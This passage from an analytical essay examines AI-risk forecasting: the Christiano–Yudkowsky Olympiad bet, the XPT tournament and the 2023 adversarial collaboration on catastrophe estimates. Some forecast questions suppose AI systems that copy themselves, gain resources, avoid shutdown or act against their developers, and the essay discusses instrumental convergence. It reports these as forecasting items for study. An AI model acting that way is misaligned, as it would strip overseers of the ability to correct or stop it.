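At that rate, 20 to 25 independent bets would yield one expected bit of evidence in favour of the better forecaster. At the same odds, the six tests that Cotra suggested betting on together in 2021 would have yielded 0.24 to 0.30 expected bits if they were independent.

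Christiano recognized that the bet was lopsided. He thought Yudkowsky should name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a yes, which would also have given Christiano more to gain from a no. The table compares the actual bet with two alternatives. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave gold a 30% chance, and Christiano mentioned a bet at one-third against two-thirds for comparison.

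| Lower and higher forecast | Bits to the higher forecaster for a yes | Bits to the lower forecaster for a no | Expected bits per bet | Bets needed for one expected bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.04–0.05 | 20–25 |
| 8% and 30% | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.21–0.30 | 3–5 |
| 33% and 67% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |

A yes gives one bit of evidence in both the first row and the last, but the expected evidence from the last bet is about seven times as great, because the forecasters assign very different probabilities to an outcome that both think could easily happen.

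Even the one bit that Yudkowsky won may overstate the evidence. A commenter on Christiano's post thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong and suggested multiplying it by about 1.05, which is 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. In response to the criticism, he moved the doubling rule to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

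### What Christiano said a loss would change

Christiano also recorded in advance how an AI winning gold would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, an update of one bit. His probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff would rise from 30% to about 50%, or 1.2 bits. He reasoned that gold would mean takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth gains from larger models.

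For his probabilities to be consistent, a no had to move him slightly the other way. Since he gave a yes an 8% chance, a no should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7% and his 30% to about 28.3%.

The 2025 result was weaker than the one those figures assumed. Christiano had said that his update would go in the same direction but be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

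He also expected the bet to provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. It also did not test whether trends continue, because machine theorem proving had almost no trend in 2021. His argument for steady progress was about crowded, well-funded fields, and few people had invested in theorem proving. He called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

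By 2025 the field was more crowded, and the results from then on fit Christiano's general picture fairly well. Two rival laboratories reached the same score in the same month. The best AI score rose from 28 to 35 to 42 in successive years, a gain of one problem each time, while the time taken fell from days to hours. But three contests with different problems are weak evidence of a trend, and neither man had bet on how the score would rise. One could reasonably give Yudkowsky the bit for gold and still see the years from 2024 to 2026 as mild evidence for gradual progress.

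### Epoch AI's doubts about the 2025 result

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were mostly an accident of that year's problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen rated the five problems that the systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. He rated the sixth at 50, as he had only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. A typical Olympiad has two hard problems, but this one had only one, which was exceptionally hard.

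AI had already solved harder problems than any of the five. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Epoch AI also found little originality in the proofs. On problem 1, a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models wrote paragraphs of algebra to reach the same step.

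Epoch AI credited the models with reliability. The models had one submission per problem, and their five proofs, written in a form that computers can't check automatically, contained no logical gaps.

Epoch AI's own forecasts suggest that the result was somewhat more surprising than this. Before the contest, it gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. It expected less of language models, giving a 60% chance that the best of them would solve three problems, but the best solved five. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a clearly creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, and both models solved problem 3. That problem turned out to be of medium difficulty, which explains much of the error, but the general-purpose systems still did better than a close observer had expected a few weeks earlier.

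The bet and Epoch AI's analysis also measure surprise from different dates. Christiano made his 8% forecast in early 2022, when he thought even a bronze medal was unlikely. By July 2025, anyone following the field had seen the silver-level result and the American olympiad problem, which made up most of the evidence against his forecast. Epoch AI asked what the contest added to that evidence.

Its analysis weakens the case for treating gold as a precise threshold. If the exam had included a second hard problem, the same two systems might have solved only four problems, and whether that was enough for gold would have depended on how well a few dozen human contestants did. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck from the start. The perfect scores of 2026 depend less on it, since a system that solves every problem wins gold wherever the threshold falls.

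### How little of this concerned catastrophe

The bet barely met the first condition for a useful test, because the two forecasts, 8% and 16%, were not far apart. It was also a crux for Christiano's views on when transformative AI would come and how suddenly. Neither man said the outcome would change his probability of an existential catastrophe, and Christiano didn't think the danger depended much on the speed of takeoff.

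Expecting transformative AI sooner could still raise a person's estimate of near-term risk. Suppose that their probability of catastrophe by 2040 is the chance of transformative AI by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI proves catastrophic. If a gold medal raises the first chance from 25% to 40% and doesn't change the second, the probability of catastrophe rises by a factor of 1.6. It goes from 12.5% to 20% for a pessimist who puts the second chance at 50%, and from 0.1% to 0.16% for an optimist who puts it at 0.4%. They still disagree as much as before about how likely such AI is to be catastrophic. Over the whole century the effect nearly disappears, because most people on both sides of the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI by 2100.

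Yudkowsky's side of the bet wasn't distinctive either. One commenter took the same side, probably for different reasons, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. A win for Yudkowsky was therefore also a win for many researchers who didn't expect AI to kill everyone, so it can't show that his reasons were better than theirs. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people with a much wider range of views on extinction forecast the same event.

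After the result came in, another reader admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a bet closer to their real dispute, including one on an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction. They found no such clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world. Under his 2022 post, Christiano offered one more bet, on world economic growth. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found his own terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the world ended.

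## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the tournament that also included a question about Olympiad gold, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered near-term and long-term questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's summary for the institute reverses these numbers, but it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI catastrophe, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and others worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

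### Stages and rewards

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes.

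Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more. The organisers hoped some of the shorter-range questions would provide early signs of the long-range risks, though they knew such signs were hard to find. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

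For the shorter-range questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One common version charges a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.21:

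0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If they say 10% instead, they expect a penalty of 0.25.

A small bonus in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder in 2022, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which pays people for predicting what other participants will say. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Teammates voted on which comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

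### The gap over the century

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
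| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. The extinction forecasts are about three bits apart, which is a large disagreement but much smaller than the 8.4 bits between the two sides of the 2023 study, whose organisers chose people for their opposing views.

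The ratios between the two groups' forecasts are largest for 2030. The experts thought an AI catastrophe by then was 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction 200 times as likely. Even so, these near-term forecasts are almost useless as a test. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that 2030 would pass without an AI catastrophe and the experts gave 99.65%, so that outcome would provide only about 0.005 bits of evidence in the superforecasters' favour.

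Part of the long-range gap came from disagreement about the timing of powerful AI. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' thus fell from about nine to six for 2100, and was little more than two for 2200. Only 23 AI experts answered these questions, and the survey didn't define extinction, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

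Four months of argument changed few minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, or about one bit, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, or about 0.4 bits. The gap narrowed because the experts moved further, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' original view. Karger didn't want to make much of even this, because he thought that news during those months, including more attention to AI safety, might have reassured the experts as much as anything the superforecasters wrote.

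Karger and colleagues found it puzzling that participants would be so stubborn if they were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the right answer would not soon embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts and overestimated how worried other people were. In the interview, Karger gave an explanation for the short-range agreement that is more favorable to the pessimists. An exponential curve looks almost flat near its beginning, so people who expect very different futures can make the same forecast for the next two years.

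The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, tended to be optimists. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, lower than the median for all superforecasters. These forecasts deserve more trust if skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to predicting the world, but the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also got higher scores than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been discussing forecasts with for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

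### Agreement on the near-term questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's original report on the tournament found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. A reader quotes the sentence in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament's largest long-range disagreement was about extinction from AI, so the indicators meant to reveal that disagreement early had mostly failed to do so.

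Karger explained that the researchers ranked participants by their estimates of AI risk, took the top and bottom thirds, and looked for questions on which the two groups' median forecasts were far apart. They found some differences but very few large ones in the near term.

On at least some questions about AI progress, AI experts and superforecasters differed more than the most and least worried thirds did. The table gives the main forecasts that Karger and the institute have described.

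| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest AI training run by 2024 | $65 million | $35 million |
| Year by which AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| Year of the first "advanced AI", defined by a list of abilities | 2046 | 2060 |
| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, affirms by 2030 that general AI exists | 9% | 1% |
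| World output grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |

Karger described the two groups' forecasts of AI's abilities as remarkably close. Both expected machines to write bestsellers and pass demanding tests within a few decades. These forecasts were close compared with the eightfold difference in the groups' extinction forecasts, but the experts expected the abilities 12 to 14 years sooner than the superforecasters did and forecast almost twice as much spending. In September 2024, Karger expected both spending forecasts to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

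The forecasts of economic growth were much further apart, by roughly a factor of ten. Karger thought this difference was close to the source of the disagreement about risk. A person can expect AI to become very capable but also expect regulation and slow adoption to spread its effects over many years. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also found that they disagreed about growth while agreeing on most questions about AI's abilities. But the tournament's growth question runs to 2100, so it can't be a near-term test unless the growth comes early.

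The experts also disagreed among themselves. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' estimates grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the experts' spread tripled. Discussion seems to have brought the superforecasters closer to agreement but not the experts, so the experts' median represents a less unified opinion.

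The "surprisingly high" agreement on 45 indicators is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because many of the indicators had nothing to do with AI. Fear of AI gave people little reason to disagree about the price of hydrogen, for example. Participants also answered only some of the questions, so a third of them could be a small group on any one question. The median of a small group can vary a lot by chance, so the researchers might have missed moderate differences.

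In a post on the institute's next steps, Avital Morris concluded from the agreement that at least some of the questions had failed as early signs of existential risk.

The agreement is evidence that the two sides predict the same events. The tournament didn't ask participants how each short-range outcome would change their estimates of extinction, so the agreement doesn't show how much the events matter to them. Two people who both expected $50 million of spending might have reacted quite differently to news of $500 million. The institute planned to ask about those reactions next.

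### What happened to the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

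However, individual participants didn't beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both methods do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was probably enough to beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the trend. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he would simply extrapolate for the next few years, which would have worked well on these questions.

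AI progress was the main exception to the pattern of slow change. Participants had forecast AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which two language models did in July 2025. Both groups had thought all four results unlikely, especially the superforecasters.

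| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Bits for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The experts' figure for Olympiad gold is close to Christiano's 8%, and about half of what Yudkowsky gave it.

Participants' accuracy did not correlate with their long-range views on any of the risks, including AI. The institute checked this by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing the groups' estimates of risk by 2100.

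These results seem to conflict. The experts were more worried about AI and better at predicting its most surprising advances, yet the more accurate participants were no more worried than the rest.

### Why six bits is too many

Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits of evidence. If the calculation were sound, an onlooker who had trusted both groups equally would now be more than 98% confident in the experts.

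It assumes that the four outcomes were independent, which they plainly weren't. Language models improved much faster than people had expected, and this raised all the scores. Assuming independence, the experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four results, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 1 in 32,000 chance. Hardly any forecaster would have accepted such odds, since anyone who had seen three of the results would have thought the fourth much more likely.

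The opposite extreme is to assume that all four outcomes would happen in a single "fast progress" future and that none would happen otherwise. On average, the experts gave the outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. If those were their probabilities for the fast future, the four results together favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, or 1.3 bits. The true figure is probably between 1.3 and six bits, and it should be nearer the lower end because three of the four outcomes were scores on written tests for the same kind of system.

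The percentages also summarize groups whose members held different views. Imagine that half the experts gave each of the four results a 40% chance and the other half gave each 10%, for a group average of 25%. If the results are treated as independent, they would favour the confident half by 256 to 1, far more than they favour the experts over the superforecasters. This would tell us about extinction risk only if we knew whether the confident half was also the more worried half. Karger's comparison of the most and least worried participants suggests that any such link was weak. He added that even among the experts, those who disagreed about trends in computing costs didn't seem to disagree much about risk.

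The institute singled out these four questions because their results were surprising, and surprising results always favor forecasters who gave unlikely events more probability. Suppose an expert gives 25% to each of many independent events and a superforecaster gives 10%. On a logarithmic score, the expert gains 1.3 bits on the superforecaster for each event that happens and loses 0.26 bits for each one that doesn't. Five non-events would therefore offset the expert's gain from one surprise, and 20 would offset the gain from all four.

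The superforecasters did come closer on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts on climate technology expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Someone interested only in AI could reasonably ignore these results, because the AI experts were different people, but would still have to count every AI question, including those on which nothing remarkable happened.

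Experts are also not the same as pessimists. A typical AI expert put extinction by 2100 at 3%, which most of the pessimists in the 2023 study would have considered low. The experts knew more about language models, which would have helped optimists and pessimists alike to forecast MMLU. So the experts could do better on AI even though accuracy and worry were unrelated across the whole tournament, especially as the overall accuracy scores also covered hydrogen and nuclear weapons. A score that combines every subject might hide a link between worry and accuracy on the AI questions alone.

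Even an onlooker who accepted all six bits wouldn't change their estimate of extinction much. If they trusted both groups equally at first, they would average 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. Six bits would make them trust the experts almost completely and raise their estimate to 3.0%, while the more realistic 1.3 bits would raise it to 2.3%. Either change is equivalent to less than one bit of evidence about extinction itself.

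The experts' advantage in forecasting AI itself is probably real, because a similar advantage appeared in a separate contest. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The two contests overlapped in time and both used MATH, so their results are not fully independent. Still, they are a reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts of the next benchmark, though not necessarily their forecasts for 2100.

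### Complaints about the tournament

Several participants thought the debates were too shallow to change anyone's mind. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one described a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Replies often took more than a week, and by then the details of the argument were hard to remember. The same participant once spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that written comments could handle such complicated subjects. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

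Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and found the quality uneven. In some, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinions, and the discussion would get no further. In others, one person pointed out a fact that the other had overlooked, and the other changed their forecast.

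This complaint is more relevant to the failure to persuade than to the near-term agreement, because people can make similar forecasts of AI spending without understanding each other's arguments. The institute took the complaint seriously enough to design its 2023 follow-up study around closer engagement between the two sides.

Critics also said that the tournament had too few specialists in machine learning. Only about 30 AI experts took part, and fewer answered the optional questions, so the institute had to combine them with other experts when it reported some forecasts of computing costs and spending. The shortage weakens the evidence that the two sides agree about the near term, because people who know the technology well might disagree about details that a nuclear specialist or a generalist would not think to forecast.

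The choice of participants may have affected the risk estimates too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect time spent in that community. Selection could also have made superforecasters look more worried than they are. Three told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

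Tiny probability estimates may also mean little, whoever gives them. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about AI extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters'. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a change of about 19 bits, although they had learned nothing about AI. That is six times the distance between the experts and the superforecasters. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

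A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested that when Karger discussed the result in 2024. If some of the long-range gap comes from how people translate "very unlikely" into a number, no near-term event is likely to resolve that part.

### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Those about AI cover the date of the first advanced system, American spending on computing research, the share of the American economy from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. These questions are closer to AI's effects on society than a mathematics test, so they might divide people with different views of risk more clearly. The results will also show whether forecasters who do well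 over five to eight years have different views of extinction from those who do well over two.

All the forecasts were made before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the AI boom began. This makes them a fairer test of foresight but a poor guide to what either side believes now.

The Bostrom question has the most lopsided odds of any the institute has highlighted. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that general AI exists, the experts will gain about 3.2 bits over the superforecasters, more than from any of the four surprises of 2025. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain 0.12 bits. The outcome will depend partly on what he counts as general AI.

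## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After complaints about the tournament's shallow debates, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people, paid them for their time and gave them a single subject. The institute had written the tournament's questions itself, but this time it asked participants to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds about catastrophe.

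### Participants and procedure

The 11 optimists, the study's "skeptical" group, came from the tournament. Each had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. To find 11 pessimists, the "concerned" group, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. It expected all 11 to put the probability of AI catastrophe above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower.

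The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist spent 31. This was partly because the organisers gave the optimists suggested readings on AI risk and held three question sessions for them with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching programme to teach the pessimists the optimists' case.

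Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, and most other discussion took place on a private forum. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short questions, meant to take about ten minutes each, and developed four longer ones that took about an hour each. Three of the longer questions resolve by the end of 2030. The fourth, about explosive economic growth, runs to 2070.

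For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen, using the rule that a person's overall estimate is a weighted average of the two cases:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

Suppose a pessimist gives catastrophe a 25% chance and some event a 20% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 45% if the event happened. Cases where the event happens contribute 9 percentage points (20% of 45%) to the 25%. The other 16 points must come from the 80% of cases where it doesn't happen, so their estimate in those cases is 20%.

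The rule also exposes contradictions. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% can't also give an event a 10% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, because those two forecasts alone imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The organisers asked for corrections, then discarded six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they were still contradictory. They dropped another seven that implied complete certainty.

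### How far the estimates moved

| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Pessimists | 25% | 20% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the optimists' and pessimists' medians fell from 8.4 bits to about 7.7. The two groups' estimates nearly overlapped, with the most worried optimist at 2% and the least worried pessimist at 2.4%.

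Little of this movement came from the discussions. The median pessimist was the same person at the start and the end, and moved from 25% to 20% because people had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited this response or the regulation they now expected, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had found the record of extinctions after humans arrived less bleak than they had assumed. Only one clearly credited the discussions, which had led them to give more weight to the possibility that an AI takes control without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

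Among the optimists, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from someone who had begun to worry about a period in which AI would have growing control over people without being clearly superior to them. Another optimist lowered their estimate partly because they expected regulation to make the technology stagnate, so political news had reassured people on both sides.

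One optimist, who started at 0.000001%, thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They noticed that this was a problem, because a forecaster who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. They multiplied the estimate by ten and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

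Some of the gap came from the strict definition of catastrophe. The median pessimist gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median optimist gave 1%, a difference of about 5.5 bits. Optimists thought killing most people would be much easier than killing nearly everyone, but still unlikely.

### Where the near-term forecasts matched

Several questions were about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Much of the pessimists' case depends on this idea. The table gives each group's median forecast for selected events by 2030.

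| Event | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% |
| Voters of one American party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
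| China and Taiwan fight an armed conflict | 30% | 25% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% |
| The American government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% |
| Researchers publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown (short question) | 40% | 1% |
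| The same finding (longer question) | 25% | 1% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |

The two sides agreed most about public opinion and about intellectual work that AI might do on request. The optimists did not have a low opinion of the technology, and their median forecast for AI solving a famous mathematics problem was twice the pessimists'. The groups disagreed more about robotics and about the chance that an AI would, without being asked, write and release software that was better than it was at writing AI (10% against 2%).

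The two sides' matching forecasts on alignment are weak evidence that they agreed, because the pessimists' side was to choose the panel that decided whether the problem had been solved. An optimist could give 5% because they expected that panel to be hard to satisfy.

Many of the widest gaps concern whether AI will behave as theories of AI risk predict. On the longer question, the pessimists' median probability that METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities was 25 times the optimists'. Such a finding would give an onlooker about 4.6 bits of evidence for the pessimists' forecasts, while its absence would give about 0.4 bits for the optimists'. The two groups disagreed much more sharply on this question than on Olympiad gold, and it is closer to the subject of catastrophe.

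Two of the pessimists who thought the finding unlikely said that avoiding shutdown would be much harder for an AI than the other two tasks. Another doubted that anyone would run such a test in a realistic setting on a model strong enough to pass it. Optimists with relatively high forecasts thought that an AI might meet the criteria in an underwhelming way, or that safety organisations had an incentive to conclude that it had met them.

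The gap over government policy is less reliable than the gap over dangerous abilities, which persisted when forecasters answered a longer question. One short question asked whether the United States would adopt at least four of twelve policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The pessimists' median was 65% and the optimists' was 15%. A longer version required five policies, which should have made a yes less likely. The pessimists' median fell to 36%, but the optimists' rose to 50%, leaving it 14 points above the pessimists' instead of 50 points below. The 80% and 10% for required testing also came from ten-minute forecasts, and nobody knows whether an hour's thought would have reversed them too.

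On the 36 questions in the full list that resolve by 2030, the pessimists' median was higher than the optimists' on 29, lower on four and equal on three. The pessimists gave higher probabilities even to events that would be good news or had little to do with dangerous AI. They thought it more likely that well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe (20% against 3%), that investment in AI would collapse (12% against 5%), and that major powers would fight a year-long war (11.5% against 2%). The optimists apparently expected fewer dramatic changes of any kind, so a large gap on one of these questions doesn't necessarily reflect a disagreement about AI risk.

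On half of the 36 questions, the two sides' medians were within ten percentage points of each other. But this measure counts short-term forecasts of 9% and 0.2% for two successive, escalating AI disasters as close. The tournament's finding of broad near-term agreement therefore does not fully hold for questions chosen for their bearing on risk. On these questions the two sides did make different predictions, most clearly about AI acting against its developers' wishes.

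### Whether the sides misunderstood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement about catastrophe: misunderstanding, different expectations for 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences that go beyond AI.

To test for misunderstanding, the researchers asked participants at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. Participants' summaries of the opposing view mostly matched what the other side had written. Pessimists knew that optimists thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps, considered it very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted arguments without evidence. Optimists knew that pessimists considered alignment an unsolved technical problem, expected fast progress, and feared that competition would make companies careless.

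Each group's summary left out something important. The pessimists' version of the optimists' case did not clearly include the argument that 2100 is too soon. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the optimists had missed the first point on the pessimists' own list, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. Both omissions concern assumptions people make before they weigh particular arguments, and such assumptions may be harder to convey in a one-hour call.

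Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, six of the 11 pessimists and seven of the 11 optimists said they were satisfied with their opponents, and the optimists had put in 80 hours. More conversation of the same kind seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

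Scholars who took part in other adversarial collaborations, surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, also rarely abandoned their original theory, though they often came away with a subtler understanding of the problem. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account of the 2023 study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle of their original report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, which they changed to its "limits" for the journal.

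### Expectations for 2030

The two sides mostly still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe when both assumed that a particular event had happened by 2030, so their disagreement didn't come only from expecting different events by then. Assuming that evaluators had found the dangerous abilities described above, the median pessimist put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the median optimist put it at 1%. By the organisers' measure, learning the answer to one of the best questions would reduce the disagreement by only about 5% on average.

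This result applies to events taken one at a time. The organisers didn't ask what people would believe if several happened together, and the effects can't simply be added. If AI evades shutdown, it is probably also more likely to improve itself, so the second discovery would change people's beliefs less than it would alone. But an optimist who could explain away any one alarming event might find three much harder to dismiss. Near-term events could therefore explain more of the disagreement than the study could measure.

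### Expectations for the longer run

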